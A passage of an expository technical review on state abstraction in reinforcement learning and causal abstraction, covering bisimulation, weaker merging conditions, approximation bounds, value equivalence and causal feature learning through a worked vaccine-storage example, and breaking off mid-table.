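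A simpler test would compare what happens after each fixed sequence of actions, but it can miss distinctions that matter to someone who acts on new information. Suppose two suppliers each deliver a crate that is equally likely to turn out intact (worth 1) or spoiled (worth 0). The first supplier's crate is already in its final condition on arrival, while a coin toss during unloading determines the condition of the second's. On arrival, the manager can accept the crate or exchange it for a substitute worth 0.6. With either supplier, accepting is worth 0.5 on average and exchanging is worth 0.6, so the simpler test does not distinguish them. But a manager who can see the condition of the first supplier's crate can accept it if it is intact and exchange it if it is spoiled, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 on average. With the second supplier, the manager must choose before the coin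 toss, so the best average is 0.6.

Bisimulation separates the suppliers because only the first gives a probability of at least 1/2, after ordering, of reaching a state in which accepting is certain to give intact vaccine. The difference has no practical value if the manager can't inspect crates on arrival. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup compare bisimulation with trace equivalence, a test based on action sequences, and find that the relationship between the two depends on how much of the state the agent can observe.

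### When the dynamics change or there are several goals

Dean and Givan write that, given the initial distinctions, "other distinctions follow as a consequence of the dynamics". New dynamics can therefore require a new partition even when the goal stays the same. Suppose the manager installs a cooler that keeps the air cold even when the door is open. Whether the door is open no longer matters, and three cells are enough: spoiled, intact-warm and intact-cold.

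Suppose instead that there is no cooler, and the manager discovers that blue walls absorb so much sunlight that the air in a blue store is always warm at the next step. Among the states with intact vaccine in cold air, state 1 is now safe, state 3 is safe if the manager closes the door, and states 2 and 4 will have warm air whatever the manager does. The algorithm gives five cells: {1}, {3}, {2, 4}, {5–8} and {9–16}. This partition separates states 1 and 2, which used to share a cell, and merges states 2 and 4, which did not, so it neither refines nor coarsens the old one. A manager who had kept only the old four cells could not construct the new partition, because the old cells don't record the colour.

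A new action can have a similar effect. If emergency cooling could save vaccine in warm air, but only with the door closed, the intact-warm cell would have to split into one cell for an open door and one for a closed door.

Serving several goals requires at least the coarsest common refinement of their partitions, and may require a finer partition. Suppose the manager also earns a reward for each step in which the door is closed. For this goal alone, the coarsest bisimulation has two cells, open and closed. Combining them with the four cells for the vaccine gives six, because the intact-warm and spoiled cells each split by the position of the door. These six cells form a bisimulation without further splitting, because each action in the store has only one possible result. If an action takes two states to the same cell in each partition, it therefore takes them to the same combined cell.

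When outcomes are random, the common refinement can fail. Suppose two batches, A and B, can be stored in two ways. On a shared power line, both batches survive or both spoil, with equal probability. With a generator that can cool only one batch, exactly one survives, and it is equally likely to be A or B. Someone who cares only whether A survives can merge the two arrangements, since A survives with probability 1/2 in either, and so can someone who cares only about B. But a manager who needs at least one intact batch succeeds with probability 1/2 on the shared line and probability 1 with the generator.

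The common refinement of the two partitions still keeps the arrangements in one cell, although they lead to its "both intact" and "only A intact" cells with different probabilities. The manager therefore has to run the splitting algorithm again from the common refinement, which produces the coarsest bisimulation that respects both goals. This bisimulation can keep more distinctions than a particular combination of the goals requires. If the manager values the two batches equally and adds their values, both arrangements are worth one intact batch on average, but bisimulation still separates them because it compares the whole distribution over cells.

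## Weaker state abstractions and what each one preserves

Bisimulation can separate states even when the difference between them never affects what anyone should do. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares bisimulation with four less demanding conditions for merging states. These conditions use *action values*. The action value of *a* in state *s* under a policy is the expected discounted reward from taking *a* in *s* and following the policy afterwards. The *optimal* action value is the action value under the best possible policy.

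Suppose the store manager discounts rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step. Vaccine that stays intact forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the air is cold and the door is open, waiting earns 1 now and 0.9 at the next step, and then the vaccine spoils.

| Cell | Value of "close" | Value of "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, cold, closed | 10 | 10 |
| Intact, cold, open | 10 | 1.9 |
| Intact, warm | 1 | 1 |
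| Spoiled | 0 | 0 |

These action values are optimal, and they are the same under every policy, because the manager's choice matters only in the cell "intact, cold, open", and the store never returns to that cell after leaving it.

### Five conditions for merging states

The next table lists the conditions from most to least demanding, with the number of cells in the coarsest partition of the store that satisfies each one. *Q-learning*, a standard method, learns from experience without first building a model. It keeps an estimate for each cell and action, and after each step it moves the estimate for the cell and action just used towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next cell.

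| What merged states must share | Cells in the store | What the coarse model ranks correctly | Does planning find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of moving to each cell | 4 | All lotteries over histories | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | 4 | All policies that use only the cells | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal action values | 4 | The actions in each state, if optimal play follows | Yes | Yes |
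| A best action and its value | 3 | The best policy | Yes | Yes, but its estimates may never settle |
| A best action | 1 | Nothing for certain | Not always | Not always |

The results on planning and Q-learning come from *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman). *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the formal conditions and the theorem that orders them, so that a partition that meets one condition also meets every condition below it.

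The top three conditions give the same result for the store, but they can give different results in other cases. For example, bisimulation separates the shared power line from the generator that can cool only one batch, even though the two have equal action values under every policy if the manager values the batches equally and has nothing left to decide.

To see the next difference, suppose a delivery takes one step to unload. During that step, the vaccine is intact and the manager's actions have no effect. One crew leaves the door closed and another leaves it open. If the manager acts optimally afterwards, both deliveries are worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so their optimal action values are equal. If the manager always waits, the delivery with the open door is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. A model that merges the two can still find the best policy, but it can't evaluate a manager who always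 waits.

As in bisimulation's guarantee, "every policy" means every policy that treats merged states alike. Without this restriction the ordering would fail, because a manager who closes the door only if the walls are white gives different action values to two bisimilar deliveries with open doors, one with white walls and one without.

### Sharing a best action and its value

Closing the door is a best action in both cold cells with intact vaccine, where it is worth 10. When the door is already closed, waiting is just as good, so the manager has to break the tie in favour of "close". The two cells can then merge into one, "intact, cold".

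To plan with the merged cell, the manager must weight each state in it and average the states' rewards and transition probabilities. If the open-door and closed-door states get equal weight, waiting once and then playing optimally scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 5.95. Closing scores 10, so the planner closes the door.

This works in general, provided every state has a positive weight. All the states in a cell have the same optimal value, so an action's coarse value is the weighted average of its optimal action values in those states. The shared best action reaches the optimal value in every state, and no average can exceed that. Because the weights are positive, another action can tie with it only by being optimal in all of them. If the manager instead gives open doors a weight of zero, waiting also scores 10, and a planner that chooses to wait will spoil the vaccine whenever the door is open.

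The merged cell no longer gives "always wait" a definite value. The policy is worth 10 behind a closed door and 1.9 behind an open one, or 5.95 on average if the two are equally likely. The coarse model gives neither figure nor their average. In that model, each wait leads to warm air with probability ½ and back to the same cell with probability ½, so the value *v* satisfies

*v* = 1 + 0.9(0.5 × 1 + 0.5*v*),

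which gives about 2.64. The model is too pessimistic because it draws the door's position afresh at each step, when in fact a closed door stays closed. If the manager could also sell the batch for a one-off reward of 4, the coarse model would rank selling above always waiting, which is the wrong way round on average. That would matter if the door jammed open or shut and closing it was no longer possible.

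A longer memory would help here, because if the air is still cold after one wait, the door must be closed. But *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives a four-state example in which no fixed length of memory is enough. Two of the states share a cell, and an agent can repeat an action there any number of times. To predict what a different action will then do, the agent has to remember which cell it came from before the repetitions began.

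Q-learning has a related problem. Its estimate for "wait" in the merged cell depends on how often the manager has waited behind open and closed doors, and that mix can change as the policy changes. Walsh and colleagues report that the estimates may therefore never converge, although they do if the agent gathers its experience under a fixed policy. Whether or not the estimates converge, the action with the highest one is optimal. In the store, the estimate for "wait" settles between 1.9 and 10 or keeps moving within that range, while the estimate for "close" approaches 10.

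The five conditions above for merging states concern finding an optimal policy. Evaluating a particular policy from data collected under another policy requires different conditions, which *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) develops.

An example from Walsh and colleagues shows how much a weaker condition can reduce the number of states. An agent moves around a small grid, and each state also records a colour and a counter, which can each take *d* values. One extra action changes the counter, with a penalty of 1. Another changes the colour, with a larger penalty for some colours than for others. The counter doesn't affect any optimal action value, so a partition based on those values can drop it, which reduces the number of states from order *d*² to order *d*. The colour affects the value of the colour-changing action, but that action is never the best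 one. A partition based on the best action and its value can therefore drop the colour too, and its size doesn't depend on *d*.

Finding such a partition usually requires solving the original problem first, so it seems to save no work. Walsh and colleagues justify the effort by reusing the result. Their method solves several small problems, notes which features matter in any of them, and keeps only those features in larger problems of the same kind. Their guarantee assumes a large sample of small problems. With a small sample, the method might discard a feature that matters only in a rare problem.

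### Sharing only a best action

Closing the door is a best action in all sixteen states, because it either helps or makes no difference. If merged states only have to share a best action, the whole store can become one cell. Half of its states contain intact vaccine, so with equal weights "close" and "wait" both earn 0.5 a step and are both worth 5, which gives the planner no reason to choose "close".

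Planning with the coarse model can even lead to the wrong action. Suppose the manager gets a bonus of 0.1 for airing the store on each step spent waiting while the vaccine is intact, the air is cold and the door is open. Closing the door is still far better in that situation, since it is worth 10 and waiting is now worth only 2. But the bonus applies in two of the sixteen states and raises the average reward for waiting to 0.5125. In the one-cell model, waiting is therefore worth 5.125 and closing 5, so the planner waits and the vaccine spoils.

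Abel lists this kind of abstraction as having no loss of value. That is true of the best policy that uses only the cells, which here is "always close", but not of the policy that planning finds. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still succeed, because it can test whole policies in the real environment. A manager who tried "always close" and "always wait" in a few real stores would soon see which was better.

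### States that are only nearly equal

Suppose blue walls slightly reduce the quality of the vaccine, so that intact vaccine earns a reward of 0.999 per step in a blue store and 1 in a white one. Every condition that involves rewards or values then requires the model to keep the two colours separate. But it would be strange to double the size of the model to capture a reward difference of 0.001.

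Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, limit what such a merge can cost. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action. The best policy in the coarse model then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy in the original, whichever state it starts from. The proof has three steps:

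1. Averaging over a cell changes an action value by at most ε, and the same can happen at every later step. With discounting, the coarse action values are therefore within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones.
2. The planner may overrate the action it chooses by that amount and underrate the best action by the same amount. Its choice is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best action, if optimal play follows.
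3. The policy can lose this much at every step, which divides the total by 1 − γ once more.

Intact vaccine that stays cold is worth 10 in a white store and 9.99 in a blue one, so ε is 0.01 and the loss is at most 2. The actual loss is zero, because closing the door is still best for both colours. The bound is loose, but it proves that the planner will close an open door, since waiting would lose about 8.1. Step 2 gives a sharper test of a single decision, which is that the planner can't choose an action more than 0.2 worse than the best.

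The bound soon stops being useful as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so no policy can lose more than that, and the bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. This threshold is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most one step's maximum reward requires action values that agree to within 0.00005.

Abel and colleagues also bound the loss for states with similar one-step models. If rewards and the chances of moving to each cell differ by at most ε, and there are *n* original states, the loss is at most (2ε + 2γ(*n* − 1)ε)/(1 − γ)³. For the two colours, ε is 0.001 and *n* is 16, so the bound is 29, but no policy in the store can earn more than 10.

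We can do much better by comparing the two models directly. Take any policy that uses only the cells, and let Δ be the largest difference between its values in the coarse and original models. Let ε be the largest difference in rewards within a cell, and δ the largest total probability that would have to move between cells to make two merged states' transitions agree. One step contributes an error of at most ε from the reward and γδ/(1 − γ) from the transitions, and any error from later steps is discounted by γ. So

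Δ ≤ ε + γδ/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ [ε + γδ/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

For the two colours, δ is zero and Δ is at most 0.01. By the same gap test that applied to single choices, any two such policies are therefore ranked correctly if their coarse values differ by more than 0.02. The best coarse policy loses at most 0.02, whereas the other two bounds allowed losses of 2 and 29. Δ is more sensitive to small errors in the transitions. If δ were 0.002, Δ could be as large as 0.19.

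Bounds based on optimal action values are also limited because they concern only the best policy. Even with a smaller ε, they can't be used to rank two policies that are both far from optimal.

Near-equality, like the manager's indifference between 4.0 and 4.1 degrees, isn't transitive, so it doesn't determine a partition. To get a partition, Abel describes rounding action values up to the next multiple of some width *d* and merging states whose rounded values agree. With a width of 1, states worth 8.1 and 8.9 share a cell, but states worth 8.9 and 9.1 do not. The boundaries are arbitrary and may create unnecessary cells, but the loss is still at most 2*d*/(1 − γ)².

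### Bisimulation metrics

Instead of choosing a tolerance first, one can measure how far apart two states are. Ferns and colleagues introduced *bisimulation metrics* for this purpose in 2004. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, describe a general version. With the usual choice of weights, the distance between *s* and *t* is

*d*(*s*, *t*) = maxₐ [ |*R*(*s*, *a*) − *R*(*t*, *a*)| + γ*W*(*P*(*s*, *a*), *P*(*t*, *a*)) ].

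Here *P*(*s*, *a*) is the distribution over next states, and *W* is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is circular because *W* depends on *d*, but exactly one *d* satisfies it. A program can find it by starting with *d* = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. The distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

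The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. If no cell contains states more than 2ε apart, the optimal values in the coarse model are within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. The white and blue stores are at most 0.01 apart, so merging them changes the optimal values by at most 0.1. With equal weights, the actual change is 0.005.

Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, a single bad action can make the distance between two states large. In the example, intact vaccine in a closed store with cold air is at distance 10 from spoiled vaccine and 9 from intact vaccine in warm air. Open and closed stores with cold air differ only in what happens after "wait", so the distance between them is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the manager merges them, the bound allows an error of up to 81. The actual error in the optimal values is zero, which follows from the weaker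 condition on best actions and their values discussed earlier.

Pablo Castro proposed a version in 2020 that compares states under one policy instead of under every action. Open and closed stores are at distance 0 under "always close" and 8.1 under "always wait". This version is less pessimistic, but as Allen and colleagues point out, both it and the partition have to be updated whenever the policy changes. A manager who had merged the cells under "always close" could not use the result to find out what waiting would cost.

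Kemertas and Jepson add that the original metric can take longer to compute than solving the full MDP. In the worst case, the time grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by more than 32. They prove that the Sinkhorn distance, a faster approximation of the Wasserstein distance *W*, keeps the same guarantees. It never underestimates *W*, so its only drawback is that the program may merge fewer states than it safely could.

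### Models that are right only where planning needs them

A model can also keep all its states and be wrong about them in ways that don't affect planning. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition for this. The condition depends on a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign a number to each state. For a policy π and a function *v*, the *Bellman update* of *v* in state *s* is the expected reward for one step of π plus γ times the expected value of *v* in the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for the chosen sets if they give the same update for every policy and function in them.

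In the store example, with sixteen states and two actions, a full transition model has 16 × 2 × 15 = 480 free numbers. Suppose the model has to be right for all policies, but only for functions that are constant within each of the four bisimulation cells. It must then give the right probability of moving into each cell, which fixes 96 of the numbers. The other 384 concern where the store ends up within a cell, and they can all be wrong. For instance, the model could have the walls change colour at every step. Checking the model on two policies, "always close" and "always wait", is enough to cover all policies, since every other policy chooses between these two actions in each state.

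Grimm and colleagues prove that when a program can represent only a limited class of models, training a model to predict the next state may not yield a value-equivalent one, even if the class contains one, because a different model may fit the observed transitions better.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to choose functions by requiring only that the model give each chosen policy its correct value in every state. Many models can meet this requirement even when the set includes all policies, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the real environment. Correct values for all deterministic policies, which never choose an action at random, are enough to guarantee this. A model that meets only this weaker requirement can still give the wrong value to a policy that randomises, so it may preserve the best policy without preserving the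 ranking of all the others.

The guarantee can fail if the set leaves out even one deterministic policy, because that one may be the only optimal policy. Suppose the manager's model has been checked only against "always wait", and the door in the model is stuck, so "close" leaves it open. The model gives "always wait" its correct value in all sixteen states. But from an open store with cold air, it gives "close" a value of 1.9, the same as "wait", so the manager sees no reason to close the door and may lose 8.1.

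This bears on MuZero, the planning program whose model proved poor at judging unfamiliar policies. Its training compares predicted rewards, values and policies with targets, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that it sets no explicit target for the transitions. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss also reduces an upper bound on the error in policy values. They used this result to change the training, which brought a small but significant improvement on Atari video games. He relates models of this kind to the abstraction that preserves action values under a chosen set of policies. In practice, the set contains the policies covered in training, far fewer than all deterministic policies.

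### Realizable abstractions

All the abstractions so far compare states one step at a time, so they can't merge the successive stages of a longer activity. Suppose a guard fetches ice along a corridor that takes three steps to walk. Bisimulation can't merge the three positions, because only a guard at the far end leaves the corridor at the next step. An MDP homomorphism can also relabel actions, but it still can't merge the positions.

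*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) instead lets one coarse action stand for an *option*, a policy that runs until the agent leaves the cell. A coarse action is *realizable* if a single option, from every state in which the agent can enter the cell, collects at least the reward the coarse model predicts inside the cell and reaches each neighbouring cell with at least the predicted discounted probability. The definition allows small shortfalls, up to α for the reward and β for the probabilities, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

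For the corridor, arriving after three steps has a discount of 0.9³ = 0.729. A coarse model with a single corridor cell can match this if the guard stays in the cell with probability *p* at each step, where

0.9(1 − *p*) / (1 − 0.9*p*) = 0.729.

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.70. The coarse guard takes about 3.3 steps on average instead of exactly 3, but the discounted value of fetching ice is right. The model would work poorly for a goal with a deadline, such as delivering ice within three steps, because it gives the guard about a 0.66 chance of leaving by then when the true chance is 1.

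A realizable model might promise very little, so the guarantee also needs the model to be *admissible*: for every option there must be a coarse action that promises at least as much. If both conditions hold, carrying out the best coarse policy loses at most

[α(1 − γ′) + β*k*] / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)],

where *k* is the number of coarse states and γ′ is the coarse model's discount factor. With exact promises the loss is zero. With four coarse states, both discount factors at 0.9, α = 0 and β = 0.0001, it is at most 0.4. If β rises to 0.0025, the bound reaches 10 and excludes nothing.

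Cipollone and colleagues prove that every MDP homomorphism gives an admissible and perfectly realizable abstraction, but that not every such abstraction is a homomorphism. Since they treat bisimulation and homomorphism as equally expressive, their notion is strictly more permissive than both. It still doesn't allow every merge. In one of their examples, the agent can enter a room at two places, 11 and 21 steps from the exit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discount for reaching the exit is about 0.57 from the nearer entrance and 0.34 from the farther one, so no single value in the coarse model is right for both. If the agent comes to the two entrances from different rooms, the coarse model can have a separate value for each, because its values may depend on the previous cell.

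The guarantee covers the best policy but not the ranking of the others. An option may do better than the model predicts for its coarse action, so the model can undervalue a policy and rank it too low. The merged cell simplifies the plan, but carrying out the plan still requires the finer distinctions, because the guard has to know where they are in the corridor to walk down it. Cipollone and colleagues' learning algorithm, which builds on this idea, can lower coarse rewards that prove too optimistic, but it takes the partition as given and can't repair one that merges the wrong states.

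## Causal abstraction: keeping the effects of actions without losing the best one

The abstractions so far simplify an MDP, in which a table gives the chance of each next state. Many models instead describe a system by variables that affect one another, such as the door, the air and the vaccine. Researchers in *causal abstraction* study when a simpler model of this kind still predicts the effects of actions. Their main definitions don't include a goal, so a simplified model can correctly predict the effects of every action, as far as its coarse variables describe them, and still rank the wrong action first.

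### Causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* consists of variables that the model explains, outside factors that it takes as given, a probability distribution over those factors, and a set of functions. Each explained variable has one function, which computes its value from the other variables and the outside factors. In a model of the store, the outside factors might be whether a worker forgets to shut the door and whether the power fails. The door is open if the worker forgets. The air is warm if the door is open or the power fails, and the vaccine spoils if the air is warm. A thermometer shows "warm" if the air is warm and "cold" if it is cold.

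An *intervention* replaces a variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. If the manager sets the door to "closed", the air is warm only if the power fails, which also changes the probabilities for the vaccine and the thermometer. If the manager sets the thermometer to "cold" by holding an ice cube against it, nothing else in the store changes. Observing a cold reading gives good evidence that the vaccine is intact, but forcing one does nothing to protect the vaccine. A causal model therefore gives one distribution for observing the system and a separate one for each intervention. When the manager's options are interventions, each option is a lottery over states.

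### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a test for simplified causal models in 2017, which Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, restate and criticise. The test uses a map τ from detailed states to coarse states and a map ω from the interventions allowed in the detailed model to those allowed in the coarse one. There are then two ways to get from a detailed intervention *i* to a distribution over coarse states:

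- Carry out *i* in the detailed model, then apply τ to the result, adding up the probabilities of all detailed states that share a coarse state.
- Use ω to find the matching coarse intervention, then carry that out in the coarse model.

The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if both routes give the same distribution for every allowed intervention:

τ(*P*_detailed after *i*) = *P*_coarse after ω(*i*).

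In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 people vote on a proposition, and a campaign can try to sway them with two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model replaces the 99 votes with three group totals and the overall count with the name of the winning side. It is an exact transformation of the detailed model as long as the only interventions are to run or drop advertisements. If someone could also set one person's vote, it would be unclear which coarse intervention should match, since the group's total also depends on the other 32 members.

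The definition also accepts pairs of models that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the outside factors in each of two models can take only one setting, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Each model then ends up in one particular state. If τ sends every state of one model to the state that occurs in the other, both routes agree, so each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern's *τ-abstraction* excludes such cases with three requirements:

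1. Every coarse state is the image of at least one detailed state.
2. The outside factors of the detailed model map onto those of the coarse model in such a way that the two routes lead to the same coarse state for every setting of the factors. Agreement between the overall probabilities is not enough.
3. The map τ determines ω. Each detailed intervention leaves certain states possible. It matches a coarse intervention if the images of those states are exactly the states that the coarse intervention leaves possible. If no coarse intervention fits, the detailed one is not allowed.

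To illustrate the third requirement, suppose a detailed model contains an object's speed, height and mass, and a coarse model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model, because speed and height can still vary to give every combination of energies. But doubling the mass while speed and height stay the same doubles both energies. The coarse model is a τ-abstraction only if changing the mass by itself is ruled out, for example by allowing only interventions that set all three variables together.

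In the strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables, and every possible coarse intervention has a detailed counterpart.

### An exact abstraction that reverses a ranking

All these definitions preserve the distribution over the coarse variables under each allowed intervention. They don't limit which outcomes the coarse variables may merge. Suppose act 1 always yields an outcome worth 0.5, while act 2 yields an outcome worth 1 with probability 0.4 and an outcome worth 0 otherwise. A modeller merges the outcomes worth 0 and 0.5 and labels both 0.

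| | Detailed outcome | Expected utility | Coarse outcome | Expected coarse value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0 for certain | 0 |
| Act 2 | 1 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 1 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | 0.4 |

The coarse model gives the right distribution over coarse outcomes for both acts, so the abstraction is exact. It is also constructive, because the act and the outcome remain separate variables and every coarse intervention has a detailed counterpart. But the better act is act 1 in the detailed model and act 2 in the coarse one.

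As in the earlier comparison of a refrigerator with a freezer, choosing a better value for the merged outcome would not help. If that outcome is worth *v*, act 1 scores *v* and act 2 scores 0.4 + 0.6*v*, which is higher than *v* for every *v* below 1.

### Results from causal bandits

In a causal bandit problem, an agent learns by trial which intervention has the highest average reward. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) uses an abstraction to link a detailed causal bandit to a coarse one. It gives two further examples in which the abstraction is exact, but the best intervention in the detailed bandit does not correspond to the best one in the coarse bandit.

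In one example, a treatment *T* and its reward are each 0 or 1. Setting *T* to 0 gives an average reward of 0.62, and setting it to 1 gives 0.38. The coarse model has the same averages for its own treatments 0 and 1, but the abstraction swaps 0 and 1 for both treatment and reward. A 0.62 chance of a detailed reward of 1 becomes a 0.62 chance of a coarse reward of 0, so the probabilities match even though the best treatment in the detailed model maps to the worst in the coarse one. Zennaro and colleagues note that requiring the map of outcomes to preserve their order prevents this.

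A coarse model that preserves the order can still have the other failure, through a merge like that of 0 and 0.5 above. Here the detailed rewards are 1, 1.1 and 1.2, and the coarse model merges 1 and 1.1.

| | Chance of 1 | Chance of 1.1 | Chance of 1.2 | Average reward | Average coarse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set *T* to 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.115 | 0.40 |
| Set *T* to 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.100 | 0.45 |

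When only two outcomes remain, the act more likely to produce the higher one always ranks first, whatever their values. The only advantage of setting *T* to 0 is getting 1.1 more often than 1, which the coarse model can't represent.

Zennaro and colleagues then bound how much an act's average reward can change by the sum of two errors, both measured with a version of the Wasserstein distance. The *interventional consistency error* *e* is the largest distance, over all acts, between the coarse model's predicted reward distribution and the detailed distribution after coarsening. The *reward discrepancy* *s* is the largest distance between an act's detailed reward distribution and the same distribution after coarsening. The distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their averages, so by the triangle inequality an act's average reward changes by at most *e* + *s*.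 In the example with outcomes 0, 0.5 and 1, *e* is zero because the abstraction is exact, but *s* is 0.5, and act 1's average reward changes by that amount.

By the same reasoning as in the earlier test for a safe ranking, the best act stays best if

*e* + *s* < ½ × (best average reward − next best average reward).

Zennaro and colleagues state this condition with "at most" in place of "less than", but their proof works only with the strict version. Suppose one act always gives a reward of 0.6, another always gives 0.4, and the coarse model merges both rewards into 0.5. Then *e* is 0, *s* is 0.1 and half the gap is 0.1, so the two sides are equal. Both acts have the same value in the coarse model. The better act is still tied for best, but an agent that breaks the tie at random will choose the worse one half the time.

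The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, partly because *s* depends on the scale of the rewards. If a coarse model relabels rewards of 1 and 2 as 0 and 1, no ranking changes, but *s* is 1 and the condition cannot hold. Matching the scales before measuring *s* fixes this. The condition also uses the gap in the detailed model, which the manager may not know. The earlier test uses the gap between coarse values instead.

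Zennaro and colleagues also tried transferring what an agent has learned in the detailed model to an agent that uses the coarse one. Copying the best act works in the long run only if its counterpart is also the best coarse act. Another method transfers the estimated average rewards, which the second agent can correct from experience. This did better than learning from scratch when the detailed outcomes had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but worse when they had rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 10. In a test based on an online advertising campaign, where the coarse model left out when the advertisements went out, the transfer methods did better than learning from scratch. All these tests measure success by the coarse reward, so if that reward has lost part of the goal, an agent that learns faster also reaches the wrong act sooner.

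### What the outcome variable has to keep

The reversals disappear if the coarse variables keep the goal's distinctions. Suppose the goal is measurable in the coarse model, so that each coarse state *h* has a single utility, *v*(*h*). The expected utility of a detailed intervention *i* then depends only on the probabilities of the coarse states. If the abstraction is also exact, the coarse model gives those probabilities correctly, so

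expected utility of *i* = Σₕ *P*_coarse(*h* after ω(*i*)) *v*(*h*).

Every allowed intervention then has the same value in both models, and so does any random choice among allowed interventions. The coarse model can still be much simpler. In Zennaro and colleagues' example with swapped labels, the treatment affects the reward through an intermediate variable, which the coarse model could safely omit if it kept the treatment and reward labels unchanged.

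The result covers only acts in the allowed set. In the voting example, someone who wants the proposition to win needs to know only which side wins, and can compare all four combinations of advertisements correctly. But they can't use the coarse model to predict the effect of bribing voter 3. Someone who wants the largest possible majority also needs the group totals, because the same side wins whether the majority is one vote or a landslide.

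### Merging causes by their effects or by their value

So far the coarse variables came from a modeller. *Causal feature learning*, a method that Chalupka and colleagues developed, finds them in data. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, explain its two rules:

- Merge two values of a cause if setting the cause to either one gives the same probability for every effect.
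- Merge two values of an effect if they are equally likely as each other whichever value one gives the cause.

Applying the rule for causes directly would take a separate experiment for each value of the cause. Chalupka and colleagues proved that two values with the same observed effects almost always have the same effects under intervention, even if a hidden variable influences both the cause and the effect. The exceptions have measure zero among all possible probability distributions. A researcher can therefore group the values by their observed effects and then run one experiment for each group.

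Kinney and Watson argue that these rules don't take into account what anyone wants, so they merge too little in some cases and too much in others. In their invented example, someone chooses between smoking Marlboro, smoking another brand and not smoking. This table gives the probability of dying at each age.

| | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
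| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The next table gives the person's utilities, together with the expected utilities that follow from them.

| | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | −950 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 2,150 | 1,772 |
| Other brand | −990 | 1,050 | 2,050 | 2,145 | 1,729 |
| Nothing | −1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,050 | 1,947 |

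Causal feature learning keeps the two brands separate because their probabilities differ by a few thousandths. It also merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or over, because the two are equally likely under each choice.

Merging early and late deaths does no harm to this decision, although it looks absurd. Within the merged cell, an early death and a late one each have probability ½ under every choice. If we value the cell at the average of its two utilities for each choice, all three expected utilities stay the same. The rule for effects always preserves expected utilities in this way, because it makes the outcomes in a cell equally likely under every available act. The coarse model can fail when a new act is added. Suppose a screening programme lets the non-smokers who would have died before 50 live past 90. It raises the expected utility by 0.001 × 3,050, or about 3, but the coarse model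 shows no change.

Kinney and Watson's *pragmatic causal feature learning* replaces both rules with ones that use utility. It merges two values of the effect only if they have the same utility for every value of the cause, so all four age bands stay separate. It merges two values of the cause if both maximise expected utility or if neither does, so the two brands merge and "nothing" stays on its own.

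This rule keeps the best option but not the ranking of the rest. A smoker who can't quit would want to know that Marlboro is worth about 43 more than the other brand, but the merged model doesn't record it. Kinney and Watson wanted to merge the brands because they are so similar, whereas the rule merges them because neither is the best option. It would merge Marlboro with any other option that isn't the best, however bad. If "nothing" were no longer available, Marlboro would become the best option and the rule would separate the two brands, although neither had changed.

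Kinney and Watson's algorithm begins with a less drastic merge, which groups causes that have the same expected utility in the observed data without identifying which is best. They tested this step on 10,000 simulated samples in which a cause and an effect each take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2. The utilities depend on both the cause and the effect.

| Value of the cause | Expected utility | Ordinary method | Pragmatic method |
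|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.25 | Separate | Merged with 2 |
| −1 | 4.50 | Merged with 1 | Separate |
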